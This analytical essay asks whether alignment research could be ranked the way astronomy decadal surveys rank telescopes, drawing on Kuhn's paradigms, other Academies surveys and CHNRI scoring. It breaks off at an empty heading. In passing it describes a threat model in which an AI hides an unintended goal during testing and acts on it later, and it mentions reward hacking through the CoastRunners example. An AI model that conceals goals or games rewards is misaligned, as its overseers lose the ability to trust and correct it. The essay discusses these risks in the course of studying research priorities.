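# Can alignment research be ranked the way astronomers rank telescopes?

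## What does an astronomy survey rank, and what does it need to do so?

One proposal for choosing which AI alignment research to fund is to have the field rank its own projects, as American astronomers rank telescopes. About every ten years, these astronomers agree on their priorities and a programme of projects through a decadal survey, a study run by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The first appeared in 1964, and planetary scientists, solar physicists and Earth scientists have since adopted the method. Officials at NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), two of the main funders, use words like "blueprint" for the results, according to the National Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015), a review of how the four most recent surveys had worked.

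A survey-style ranking of alignment research would likewise be an ordered list of projects or areas, based on the judgement of the people who do the work and meant to guide funders. Two efforts in 2025 did part of this. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of AI reliability and security research and ranked the areas by promise, to help direct investment. A conference in Singapore produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), whose stated aim was to identify and prioritise research that people broadly agree is valuable. Both were much smaller undertakings than a decadal survey, which occupies more than a hundred volunteers for about two years and, in its recent form, employs an outside contractor to estimate what the projects would cost.

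Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend and avoid serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds such work, also wants the systems to remain under human oversight and control. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 and has since announced its first 60 grants, with total funding of £27 million. An agenda is a line of research that shares a method and a view of what the work would achieve. For example, some researchers try to read a model's internal workings, while others look for ways to contain a system that may already be working against its operators. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI would come to cause serious harm. For example, a system might acquire an unintended goal in training, hide it during testing, and act on it once people give it something important to run. *Our priority research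 areas*, the institute's call for proposals, covers two challenges: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and designing systems that never attempt them.

### How a survey runs

Astro2010, the 2010 astronomy survey, had the largest structure of the four that the Academies reviewed, and it was the first to use the outside cost checks that later surveys kept. Like every survey, it began with its sponsors, which were NASA, NSF and the Department of Energy. The sponsors and the Academies agree on a statement of task in negotiations that can last a year. The statement sets what the survey may consider, what it should take as given and which questions the agencies want answered. The National Academies quote two instructions from Astro2010's statement that had large effects. Unbuilt projects that earlier surveys had recommended had to compete again, with no presumption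 in their favour. The committee also had to develop its own cost estimates with an independent contractor, rather than simply accept figures from a project's advocates or the agencies.

The statement matters because all later work follows it. NASA disrupted the solar physics survey's schedule and budget when it changed the survey's task midway to include a mission it had first excluded.

The Academies then appoint a committee. The Astro2010 committee had 23 members, led by Roger Blandford, an astrophysicist at Stanford, and oversaw nine panels and six informal study groups. Next the committee invites white papers, in which anyone in the field can argue for a scientific question, an instrument or a change in how the profession works. Blandford recalls more than 500 white papers and proposals. Michael Moloney, who directed the study for the Academies, told Krafton in *Remembering Past Decadal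 Surveys Before the Astro2020 Report Releases* that there were over 700 white papers and that people read every one.

Most surveys have each panel choose both the science and the missions, but Astro2010 gave these jobs to separate panels. First, five science panels covered cosmology and fundamental physics, the galactic neighbourhood, galaxies across cosmic time, stars, and planetary systems. Each framed four questions and added one or two "discovery areas" where surprises seemed likely. The science panels then passed their lists to four programme panels and disbanded. The organisers had divided the programme panels by observing technique: light from space, optical and infrared astronomy from the ground, radio astronomy, and particle physics with gravitation. These panels looked for missions and facilities that could make progress on the questions. The organisers kept contact between the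 two groups to a minimum so that nobody would choose a scientific goal because it suited a favourite telescope.

For the choice among projects, the National Academies list these criteria:

- how directly the project bears on the key science questions
- whether it can address several questions, in more than one subfield
- how far it contributes to the health of the astronomical community
- its value to the nation
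- its technical readiness

The list doesn't assign weights to its criteria, so if a project was strong on breadth and weak on readiness, the committee had to decide in discussion how much each counted. The Academies themselves describe prioritisation as comparing apples with oranges, plums and grapes.

Large projects also went through an independent cost and technical evaluation (CATE). In a 2006 study, the Academies concluded that major missions were costing well above the figures earlier surveys had relied on, and in 2008 Congress told the Academies to obtain independent estimates of cost and readiness wherever possible. The Academies hired the Aerospace Corporation, and the two devised the procedure while Astro2010 was already under way.

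The evaluation requires a complete design. Designers start from a scientific goal, work out which measurements would serve it, choose instruments that could make them, and draw up one design. The contractor's analysts compare that design with records of past missions and judge how mature its technology is. They then convert each technical risk into money and time, as expected growth in the design and threats to the schedule. Their cost estimate is often higher than an ordinary independent one because it includes the growth that designs tend to undergo before launch. For Astro2010, they examined eight space missions, with estimated costs from $1 billion to $9 billion, and assessed nine ground-based projects more qualitatively because records for comparable facilities were sparse. Space missions below a threshold of $350 million to $500 million were not evaluated, since agencies pick them later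 by competition. The entire British Alignment Project would fall far below that threshold.

Price can change the scientific judgement of a mission. In the Academies' example, a mission may be good value at $500 million and poor value at $1 billion. But seeking an accurate price pushes a survey to specify instruments in such detail that engineers have little room to find a better design. The Academies therefore advise surveys to describe most large projects as "reference missions", which prove that some affordable design can do the science but don't require engineers to use it. They also suggest a quick first cost estimate, accurate to within a factor of two or three, for nearly every concept, and a full evaluation only for those still under consideration afterward.

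After the panels report, the committee ranks projects across the whole discipline. Only the committee's recommendations count; the panel reports record the reasoning. Blandford told Krafton that the hardest part was cutting more than a hundred mostly excellent proposals down to a programme that fitted a shrinking budget. Independent reviewers then check that the evidence in the draft supports its conclusions and that the report addresses the statement of task, but they do not replace the committee's judgement with their own. Agencies submit their budgets each year around September, so the field loses a year of planning and funding if the survey is late.

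The committee dissolves once the report is published. Around the middle of the decade, the Academies carry out a review, required by Congress, that compares what the agencies have done with what the survey recommended. Under the terms of the current review, the National Academies' *Review of Progress Toward the Decadal Survey*, members may not revisit the survey's scientific priorities or mission recommendations. Agencies would struggle to plan around a ranking that interested parties could reopen every few years.

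### Why missions had to come into the ranking

At a workshop in 2012, NASA's science directors suggested that surveys should concentrate on ranking the science and leave most of the engineering to the agency, because detailed mission designs left them less room to adjust when budgets or technology changed. NASA later commissioned the 2015 review and asked for an assessment of a version of this idea, in which a first report would rank the science and, after a pause for consultation, a second would cover missions.

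The reviewers rejected it, concluding that no group could prioritise across its discipline on the basis of science alone. Their main example was Astro2010, whose five science panels produced 20 questions and 6 discovery areas, all of equal standing. The survey committee did not ask the panels to rank the questions across fields, and the panels did not want to. The National Academies say that anyone can give an opinion on whether it is more important to learn if other stars have habitable worlds or how black holes grow, but no one can know.

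Missions make the choice tractable because the committee can compare their costs and technical readiness as well as their scientific value. Suppose one telescope could settle much of the question about habitable worlds with proven technology, while the best instrument for studying black holes would cost twice as much and depend on detectors that nobody has built. An astronomer who finds black holes more interesting may still agree that the first telescope should go ahead. The committee can ask where the available money would buy the most progress, which engineers and cost analysts can help answer, instead of deciding which knowledge is worth more in the abstract. Large observatories ease the conflict further. Astronomers with unrelated questions all apply for time on the Hubble Space Telescope, so they could all have supported building it.

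The committee still has to make value judgements. If two missions cost the same and are equally ready, it must weigh the value of studying planets against that of studying black holes. But missions usually differ in cost and readiness, often by a lot, which gives the committee a second way to compare them.

The Academies' word "impossible" goes further than their evidence. Astro2010 is a single case, and nobody asked its panels to rank their questions, so it doesn't show that panels would fail if they tried. The same panels had already distilled their questions from a much larger set, so scientific judgement alone did carry them some distance within each subfield. The reviewers were also close to the existing process. The National Academies record that the fourteen included the chairs of Astro2010 and of the 2013 solar physics survey, and an employee of the company that performs the cost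 evaluations. In support of the finding, the reviewers reached it even though the sponsor that paid for the review had floated the opposite idea, and people who spoke for the planetary, Earth and solar surveys insisted that separating science from missions would wreck their own procedures. The finding is best taken as consistent testimony from experienced people about what works, which is substantial evidence but not proof that a pure ranking of questions cannot exist.

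### How far practice falls short

The surveys have a mixed record of getting their programmes built. The National Academies found that, with few exceptions, the surveys recommended programmes too large to accomplish, or at least begin, within the decade. Incentives are part of the reason. Committees fear that if they plan for a poor budget, they will be given one. Teams have tended to leave out money for unforeseen problems because including it makes their missions look worse next to competing ones.

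The James Webb Space Telescope is the best-known example. The 2000 survey relied on NASA's cost estimate, and one of the survey's two chairs told Krafton that they had suspected at the time that it was too low. NASA announced a major increase immediately after the next survey, Astro2010, came out, which constrained that survey's programme. Independent cost evaluation was meant to prevent such surprises, but the Academies concede that nobody may be able to know the full cost of a very ambitious mission at the time of a survey.

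Budgets also change, and the Academies expect swings of up to 20 per cent within a few years. During part of each survey, the agencies may not disclose what they expect to receive. Some surveys prepare for shortfalls with decision rules, which set out in advance what to delay or shrink. The planetary survey of 2011 had such rules, and they proved sufficient when NASA's planetary budget dropped from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion just as the report appeared. However, Fienberg (2016) reported in *Midterm Assessment of Astrophysics Decadal Survey Released* that unforeseen constraints had slowed progress towards some of Astro2010's priorities. Thomas (2016) pointed out in *Decadal Survey Midterm Assessment Highlights Dilemmas of Game-Changing Astronomy* that the increasingly expensive projects at the top of the ranking had produced outstanding discoveries but squeezed the medium-sized projects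 that astronomers had also ranked highly.

NASA launched Astro2010's first choice among large space missions, now called the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, on 30 August 2026, sixteen years after the survey (JPL, *NASA's Dark Universe-Seeking Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope Launches*, 2026). CBS News put the cost at $4.3 billion in *Roman Space Telescope, NASA's next "great observatory," poised for Sunday launch* (2026). President Trump had repeatedly tried to cancel the mission, as Rabie recounts in *Trump Repeatedly Tried to Cancel the Roman Space Telescope* (2026). One speaker at the 2012 workshop called the surveys a "sword and shield" because they help missions first win approval and then resist cancellation. Roman fits that description, but we can't tell from one mission how much of the protection came from the ranking and how much from the money NASA had already spent.

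A high survey ranking does not always protect a mission. According to the website New Space Economy (2026), Congress effectively cancelled Mars Sample Return in January 2026, although planetary scientists had made it the highest priority of their latest survey. The same site reports that the White House has asked for a 47 per cent cut to NASA science in the 2027 budget, after Congress refused a similar request the year before.

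The current astronomy survey, Astro2020, is still at an early stage, years after the Academies published it in November 2021. SpaceNews described a 614-page report, with some plans running to the middle of the century. Its leading large space mission, which NASA calls the Habitable Worlds Observatory, is still in preparation. Cowing (2026), in *NASA SMD ROSES-25 Amendment 68*, relayed a NASA notice in August inviting proposals for precursor science. The survey also recommended a new line of medium-sized "probe" missions, one per decade, with costs capped at $1.5 billion, SpaceNews reported. As of March 2026, NASA had not yet chosen the first.

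An Academies committee reviewed the rest of the programme that month, and its notes, the *Committee on Astronomy and Astrophysics Concluding Session* (2026), show uneven progress. Congress had directed NSF to take both of the proposed American extremely large telescopes to the final design phase. Work on the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, depended on South Pole facilities where infrastructure was "sorely lacking". Members also worried that staff changes at NASA might hamper its ability to carry out the survey's recommendations. There are two giant telescope proposals partly because of how the 2000 survey handled its ranking. A chair of that survey told Krafton they wished the committee had foreseen rival proposals and recommended a way to choose between them.

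Astro2020 has not yet had an official assessment. NASA's *Call for Experts* (2026) set a 13 July deadline for suggesting members of the midterm review committee, which the Academies were still assembling that summer.

### What a ranking needs

We can infer three core preconditions for a survey-style ranking from this practice. The first is a shared purpose. Astronomers disagree about which question matters most, but they accept one another's questions as astronomy, and the broadest questions often change little from one decade to the next. They also agree on what a telescope would do, so someone whose favourite project lost can expect the winning one to collect the data its supporters promised. They disagree about how much those data are worth, and they can settle that by bargaining, taking turns or choosing an instrument that serves both sides.

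A second precondition is agreement on what counts as success. The committee needs criteria for choosing among projects, and each project needs a success criterion, a test agreed in advance of whether it has done what it was funded to do. Mission designers supply one when they trace a scientific goal to a measurement and the measurement to an instrument. The Academies want each survey to state the minimum requirements behind every mission it recommends. Without such a test, midterm reviewers could add up what agencies had spent but could not tell whether the work had succeeded.

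The third is a set of project units, which are the things being ranked. Each has a boundary, a cost and a result that a committee can compare with those of the others. In astronomy, the units are missions and facilities. Astro2010's list of 20 questions, drawn up before missions and facilities were considered, was unranked.

Three conditions help a ranking have an effect: the planners know the budget at least roughly, a client acts on the result, and the community trusts the process. The table separates what the Academies state from what is only inferred.

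| Condition | How astronomers meet it | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Shared purpose | Broad scientific questions that change slowly | Inferred: the Academies describe these questions but do not name agreement on them as a requirement |
| Agreed criteria of success | Published criteria for choosing; minimum requirements for each mission | Partly stated: the Academies call for both, but that a field must agree on what counts as success is inferred |
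| Comparable, costed units | Missions and facilities, with independent evaluation of the large ones | Stated for the space sciences; inferred for other fields |
| Known budget | A ten-year projection, with decision rules for shortfalls | Stated |
| A client that acts | Agencies that commission the survey and then carry it out | Stated |
| Trust in the process | Open white papers, broad panels, a published rationale | Stated |

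The Academies call community-wide consensus arguably the most important goal of a survey, and say that trust depends on a clear understanding of how the committee set its priorities. Everyone must get a fair hearing, including those who don't get a telescope. The reviewers found no sign of widespread dissatisfaction with the outcomes, and nobody who spoke to them called the results arbitrary. But they heard mostly from people who had taken part in surveys or used them, so the finding may make the process look somewhat better than it is.

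The four surveys under review are limited evidence about other fields, because all four had NASA as a sponsor and ended in an agreed programme. They can show that the conditions were present when rankings succeeded, but without failed surveys to compare, they cannot show that a ranking fails when a condition is missing. Researchers in nuclear physics, plasma physics, ocean science and aeronautics have produced similar studies, but the National Academies mention them without examining how well they worked.

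The history helps sort the conditions by importance. Astronomers kept producing rankings that agencies used even though budgets repeatedly failed to arrive. A ranking can also be reached without independent cost evaluation, since the five astronomy surveys before Astro2010 managed without the current procedure, though with some bad surprises. But according to the National Academies, every previous survey relied on concepts for missions and facilities, with some idea of what each could do and would cost.

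## Does lacking a paradigm rule out a ranking?

Astronomers who argue over which telescope to build already agree on most of the physics behind it. Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its schools of thought do not yet share such a foundation. If only a field with a paradigm can rank its research, the proposal to rank alignment projects fails.

### Kuhn's account

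The term "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, in which the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) used it for an achievement that a scientific community treats as the foundation for its further work. Newton's *Opticks* and Benjamin Franklin's work on electricity were both paradigms. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn says that such achievements impress enough researchers to draw them away from rival approaches and leave them plenty of problems to solve. Students learn their field from the same concrete models, so they seldom argue about fundamentals later. Kuhn called their subsequent research "normal science".

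Before Newton, people who studied light had no such common ground. Some held that light was particles coming off objects, others that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that it was an interaction between that medium and something coming out of the eye. Each school stressed the phenomena its own theory explained best. Each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to describe nature.

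Electrical research in the early eighteenth century was similar. One group treated attraction as fundamental and repulsion as a side effect, while another treated the two as equally fundamental. A third thought of electricity as a fluid and started from how it runs through conductors. Some of the fluid theorists tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Franklin's explanation of the jar was the most effective argument for his theory, and most electricians came to accept the theory, although he never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. After that they could stop debating first principles and study selected effects in detail. Without a paradigm, Kuhn wrote, every fact that might bear on a subject seems equally relevant, so researchers mostly collect whatever is close at hand.

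In his chapter on puzzle-solving, Kuhn argued that a paradigm gives a community "a criterion for choosing problems" that its members can assume to have solutions. He called these problems puzzles and compared them to jigsaws. Pieces mixed from two boxes may not fit together, so they may not make a puzzle at all. A puzzle also needs rules about what counts as a solution, since a child could arrange the pieces into an attractive picture without solving anything. Similarly, a physicist who built an instrument to measure wavelengths of light had to show from optical theory that its readings were wavelengths. Researchers who share a paradigm can therefore agree on which problems are worth attempting and on whether someone has solved one.

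### The argument against ranking

That claim suggests the following argument:

1. To rank research, a community needs a shared standard for choosing problems.
2. Only a paradigm can supply such a standard.
3. Alignment research has no paradigm.
4. So the alignment community cannot rank its research.

The conclusion follows from the premises. It's hard to deny that a ranking needs a shared standard, if that means only that everyone accepts the same criteria, not that everyone reaches the same verdict. Kuhn thought that scientists often share values but apply them differently. Einstein and Niels Bohr both cared about consistency, but Einstein found the early quantum theory so inconsistent that he thought normal research could not go on, while Bohr and others expected to resolve the difficulty by ordinary means. Members of the astronomy committees likewise share a set of unweighted criteria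 but may apply them differently.

### Does alignment have a paradigm?

In some ways alignment research looks like optics before Newton. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe three concepts of alignment, each with its own research programme. They argue that a realistic measure may promote alignment under one concept and work against it under another, and trace the conflict to different threat models and views of what is desirable. This would be a deeper split than the one in optics, where a good experiment by one school did not harm the others. But theirs is a position paper about concepts, and it does not include data on how many researchers hold each one.

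Researchers also still debate what counts as evidence. In online essays, the alignment researcher Nora Ammann has asked how the field should measure progress and which scientific metaphors mislead it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes turning her reflections into enforceable rules, such as preregistration, in which researchers publish a study's design before they run it. Kuhn thought that researchers with a paradigm learn most of their standards in training rather than from written rules. The proposal is therefore evidence that alignment lacks a paradigm, but only weak evidence, because medical researchers also write down rules for preregistration.

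A stronger reason to call the field pre-paradigmatic is that its schools may find it hard to settle their disputes by experiment. Franklin could win over other electricians by explaining a device they could all examine. Alignment researchers can experiment on today's models, but many of their disputes are about more capable systems that nobody has built. Two schools may expect the same result from every experiment possible now and still disagree about whether a method will work later. People who think results carry over well from present models to future ones can expect ordinary research to bring the schools together. Those who think results carry over badly don't expect this, and some want researchers to work directly on the assumptions behind each agenda.

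One alignment researcher has objected that the field is called pre-paradigmatic almost entirely within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much of this research, and on the online forums around it. According to this researcher, many people have already chosen an existing framework and used it to design alignment methods, but forum readers give more attention to tentative first steps. Some funders also say they want to support pre-paradigmatic work, which gives the people they fund a reason never to get past that stage. These points are a good reason to discount how often people repeat the description, but a label used by only one community could still fit the whole field.

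Recent papers do refer to paradigms in the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) aims to characterise the "dominant paradigm of value in AI research" from a close reading of 94 papers. It starts with four that it treats as canonical, each with more than 1,000 citations. These include early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. That work is in one respect a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, because it is a concrete achievement that other researchers copied and refined, and that gave them further problems to work on.

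But the authors chose the four papers by their own judgement and citation counts, and a much-cited technique need not be a foundation that the whole field accepts. Someone who fears that a capable model will hide its aims from the people rating its answers could use the technique every day and still think it does nothing to solve the main problem.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes an "AI Safety paradigm" that began with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this account, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their concerns into a technical agenda of five problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Another was scalable oversight, or how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. An influential list of problems is not a paradigm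 in Kuhn's sense, however, because it lacks a solution that other researchers can use as a model.

Kuhn later made the label harder to apply. In a 1969 postscript, he separated two things he had called paradigms: the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares, and the solved problems that its members use as examples. He also gave up the idea that a field matures when it gets its first paradigm. He now thought that the competing schools of the early period have paradigms too, and that a field matures when researchers get a paradigm that reliably leads them to puzzles a clever enough person can solve. On this view, the people who study models' internal workings may have one paradigm and the people who design ways to contain untrustworthy models may have another, even if no paradigm covers both.

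The postscript also gives an example of scientists who worked together without agreeing on fundamentals. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists argued fiercely about whether atoms existed. Yet they relied on a tool from John Dalton's atomic theory, the fixed proportions in which elements combine. Kuhn wrote that how much a community has to agree on depends on what it does. Alignment researchers might likewise share methods for training and testing models while disagreeing about what future models will do.

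Other researchers think that alignment should not be modeled on natural science, because the field exists to solve a practical problem. They want it to study what future AI systems will be like and what it would mean for those systems to behave well, and then look for methods that connect the two. A field that adopted a single paradigm early could commit itself to a poor answer to either question. Kuhn left some room for such cases by setting medicine, technology and law apart from the sciences, because they exist mainly to meet a social need. He made the remark in passing, while explaining when scientists start to form specialist societies and journals.

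The claim that alignment has no paradigm is therefore roughly true of the whole field but doubtful for some of its parts. An opponent of ranking needs it to be true only of the whole field, because a survey-style ranking would have to compare projects from different schools, and those schools share no paradigm.

### Does the standard have to come from a paradigm?

Kuhn's text gives little support to the idea that only a paradigm can supply the standard for a ranking. His criterion identifies problems that researchers can expect to solve, but does not rank them by importance. He wrote that the outcome of a good puzzle need not be interesting or important. In his view, curing cancer and designing a lasting peace are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. He also warned that a paradigm can cut scientists off from socially important problems that they cannot state in its terms.

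In Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, supporters of rival paradigms have to decide which problems are more important to have solved. Kuhn thought they could do this only with criteria from outside normal science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he recognised no rules for weighing one puzzle against another.

The astronomy surveys fit this reading. Astronomers have had a firm paradigm for longer than almost any other scientists, yet Astro2010's science panels did not want to rank their questions across subfields. When the survey committee later ranked missions, it considered their cost and value to the nation, neither of which can be derived from astrophysical theory.

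So the argument conflates two standards. Researchers use Kuhn's standard to identify soluble problems, while a funder needs one for deciding which soluble problems deserve money. People in several other fields have found standards for funding decisions without sharing a paradigm.

### Social science for intelligence agencies

Kuhn thought it an open question which parts of social science had acquired paradigms, so these disciplines are a useful test. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, asked the National Academies to find the social and behavioural research that could most help its analysts. According to the resulting report, *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), nobody had used the decadal method in these disciplines before.

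The 16 committee members came from intelligence work and from a range of social sciences. They called for white papers twice, first asking intelligence staff what they needed and then asking researchers what they could offer. The calls brought in 36 and 62 papers, far fewer than Astro2010 received. The committee thought this was partly because the social sciences have no tradition of writing such papers. It did not know in advance which disciplines would matter, so it could not set up panels by discipline as the astronomers had, and it held six one-day workshops instead.

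The committee chose among topics by four criteria:

- potential impact on urgent national security priorities
- strength of the supporting evidence
- technical readiness
- use or development of new data sources and methods

It ended with four broad opportunities. Two would improve the content of analysis, through new ways of answering intelligence questions and through social research on cybersecurity. The other two would strengthen the workforce, through better systems for people and machines to work together and better preparation of analysts. The numbering follows this grouping by purpose. The sponsors had asked the committee to consider cost, but it found the range of topics too broad to estimate even relative costs realistically.

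The committee had to decide what its list was for, and that decision affected what it included. Political science and international relations hardly appear, although the committee thought them extremely important to national security. Intelligence agencies already followed those fields closely, so the committee looked for work they might be missing. If it had been asked for the most valuable social science overall, it would have produced a different list.

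The committee's members believed that a different committee would have chosen some of the same topics, including human–machine interaction and the behavioural side of cybersecurity. That is plausible but untested, since nobody appointed a second committee. In the National Academies report, they also pointed out that their task had no definite end, whereas astronomers can finish a space telescope, and that no institution links all the social sciences.

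The survey came out in March 2019. In September, committee members, federal officials and research organisations met to discuss the findings and next steps, according to COSSA's *National Academies Hosts Official Launch of Decadal Survey* (2019). That meeting isn't evidence that any agency changed what it funded. The survey shows that a committee can choose priorities across disciplines that share no foundations, as long as it has a client with a purpose. But the four themes the committee chose were so broad that a funder would still have to decide between most of the projects within them.

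### Ocean science

The National Research Council's *Sea Change* (2015), another Academies survey, came closer to a ranking. The National Science Foundation wanted its spending on ocean research infrastructure to match the scientific priorities of the coming decade. The committee collected more than 400 responses to an online consultation, gathered about 300 topics from more than 30 earlier reports, and held town hall meetings at two conferences. It sorted this material into about three dozen questions, looking for variety and ignoring how many people had made each suggestion. It then merged similar questions, leaving about 20.

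The committee had instructions to cut the list to fewer than ten questions. It used the analytical hierarchical process, in which people choose criteria, weight them and apply them one at a time. Transformative potential counted most, followed by societal impact, readiness and the potential for partnerships with other funders. The committee applied these weights by informed judgement and did not calculate scores. As a check, it also rated each question's scientific importance, and these ratings mostly agreed with those for transformative potential. The same people made both ratings, so we should expect some agreement.

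The committee chose eight questions, on subjects such as sea level, marine food webs and the formation of ocean basins. It listed them by depth, from the ocean surface to the sea floor, and did not rank them. In effect, it sorted about 20 questions into those that made the list and those that did not. That is more than Astro2010's science panels attempted across fields, and the committee did it without costed missions. It also used the result to advise the foundation on funding. *Sea Change*, a notice from the Alaska Ocean Observing System, reports that the committee recommended rebalancing the foundation's ocean portfolio, which had shifted towards infrastructure.

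Oceanography is an easier test than social science because it brings together physicists, chemists, biologists and geologists, whose disciplines have established paradigms. But the committee took its criteria from the foundation's programme managers and earlier reports, not from any of those paradigms. The most heavily weighted criterion even favours research that would upset a paradigm, since the foundation defines transformative work to include work that creates a new one.

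### Scoring health research

The most systematic of these efforts is the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, which produces a full ordering, unlike the two Academies surveys. *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development* shows how it works. Seven specialists first set the scope: low- and middle-income countries, the next ten years, and a target population of children, parents and care providers. They then emailed 348 experts to ask for three to five research options each, and 74 replied, with 406 submissions in total. In the method's next stage, experts independently score each question against criteria set in advance, and the organisers combine the scores to rank the questions.

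CHNRI organisers keep their scorers apart, whereas a decadal committee talks until its members agree. They do this because a crowd's collective opinion can be better than any individual expert's, according to one part of the series *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*. For this to work, the scorers need to have different information, avoid influencing one another and be able to draw on local knowledge, and there must be a way to combine their answers.

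More than 100 studies have used the method, according to *Research priorities to address the global burden of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*. The World Health Organization, UNICEF, the Gates Foundation and national governments, including those of China and India, have led some of them. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* describes the first use outside health, in which 37 people scored 89 ideas for research on education in poorer countries. These numbers show that funders want such rankings, but not that the top-ranked questions turned out to be the best ones to fund.

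Reviewers often objected that another group of experts would have produced a substantially different ranking. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, investigated this by repeatedly drawing samples of 15 to 90 from the scores of 91 experts in an earlier exercise, to see how the collective opinion settled as the group grew. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* reports that opinions converge considerably at about 40 scorers, based on past exercises and statistical simulations, and its own exercise had 42. The 2025 survey of AI safety research had 53 respondents in total, but stability depends on how many people scored each area.

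Adding scorers can make a ranking stable even when much of the field disagrees with it. Suppose 60 per cent of a large field would give project A a score of 5 and project B a score of 1, and the other 40 per cent would do the reverse. Across the whole field, A averages 3.4 and B averages 2.6. With 15 scorers drawn at random, B would come out ahead about 21 per cent of the time. This falls to about 7 per cent with 40 scorers and about 2 per cent with 90, though 40 per cent of the field would still rank B above A.

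Sampling from one pool of experts therefore tests only whether the result depends on which of them took part, not whether they are right or whether a pool with a different mix of schools would agree. If the second camp made up 60 per cent of the pool, B would lead just as reliably.

CHNRI researchers also measure how much the scorers agree. The pandemic study proposed a version based on entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are. If *p*ₖ is the share of experts who choose score *k*, the agreement on a question is exp(Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ). This equals 1 when everyone gives the same score and 1/*m* when the experts divide evenly among *m* scores. Both projects in the example would get about 0.51, a clear sign of division. But the formula ignores the distance between scores, so a 60–40 split between 4 and 5 would also get 0.51.

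Experts in the pandemic study agreed closely on the highest-ranked ideas, and a check for clusters in their scores found no discernible pattern. This makes it easier to read the ranking as the view of a single community. An alignment exercise would need the same check, which might well find clusters, given the differences that Jha and colleagues describe.

### The weakest premise

The weakest premise is that only a paradigm can supply a standard for choosing problems. Kuhn did not intend his criterion to order problems by importance, and in medicine, oceanography and social science, a sponsor or a group of organisers took the standard from a practical purpose. Medicine and oceanography are imperfect evidence, because they rest on mature sciences. Social science is the closest of the three to Kuhn's early period, and its survey gave the vaguest result, but the breadth of the task may explain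 that vagueness just as well as the lack of a paradigm does.

Lacking a common paradigm would still make an alignment ranking less reliable. Kuhn's puzzle-solvers can assume that their problems have solutions, and they know what a solution would look like. Without that assurance, a project's tractability score will depend more on the scorer's school of thought. A practical purpose can't remove this difficulty, but it gives people from different schools a common standard for scoring. Specialists in child health may disagree about biology and medicine and still judge a research question by whether the answer would save children's lives. Alignment researchers could do the same only if they agreed, at least roughly, on what their research should achieve.

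## Do alignment researchers share a goal?

Alignment researchers could share a goal in the sense that they want the same outcome, fear the same danger, or expect research to make AI safe by the same route. Two people can want the same outcome and still disagree about the danger or the route. But if they want different outcomes, they may not even agree on whether a project would be valuable if it worked. For example, one may want AI to do what people intend and the other may want it to avoid serious harm, and a system could do either without doing both.

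### Three definitions of the aim

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave an influential, deliberately narrow definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. He called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Christiano left out the problem of working out what is right, as well as methods such as locking an AI in a secure box, which limit the damage it can do without changing its motives. He admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system.

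Christiano preferred a narrow definition of alignment because he thought the problems it excluded were much less urgent and would probably need different techniques. His definition therefore reflected a judgement about priorities. One critic replied that some of the excluded problems were urgent too, such as helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation. To this critic, using "alignment" in Christiano's sense felt like accepting his priorities.

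Under a second definition, an aligned AI acts on justified values. Gabriel (2020) reached this definition in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* by finding faults in the alternatives. An AI that follows instructions may take them too literally. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score circled collecting points and never finished the race. An AI that follows intentions avoids this mistake, but people can intend harm. The preferences people reveal through their behaviour can also be malicious, and people who have had hard lives may have learned to want too little. Even a rational, well-informed person can want to hurt someone. Serving a person's interests is not enough either, since stealing may be in someone's interest.

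Gabriel concluded that an AI should do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Because people disagree about morality, he thought the main task was to find fair principles they could still endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral theory.

Researchers could avoid this dispute by first learning how to give an AI any values and choosing the values later. Gabriel called this the "simple thesis" and doubted it, because the training method may limit which values engineers can instil. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. That suits moral theories that tell people to maximise a good such as happiness, but it is less clear how to make such a system respect rights. If Gabriel is right, researchers who choose between technical projects are partly choosing between values.

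The third definition, from Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), is the widest. Under it, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. This includes work on bias, privacy and economic harm as well as catastrophes. Alignment is a narrower field than AI safety, but anyone who counts avoiding serious harm among its aims still has to decide which harms are serious. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept their definition if asked, even though these researchers often speak and act as if the field were mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems.

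### One project under each definition

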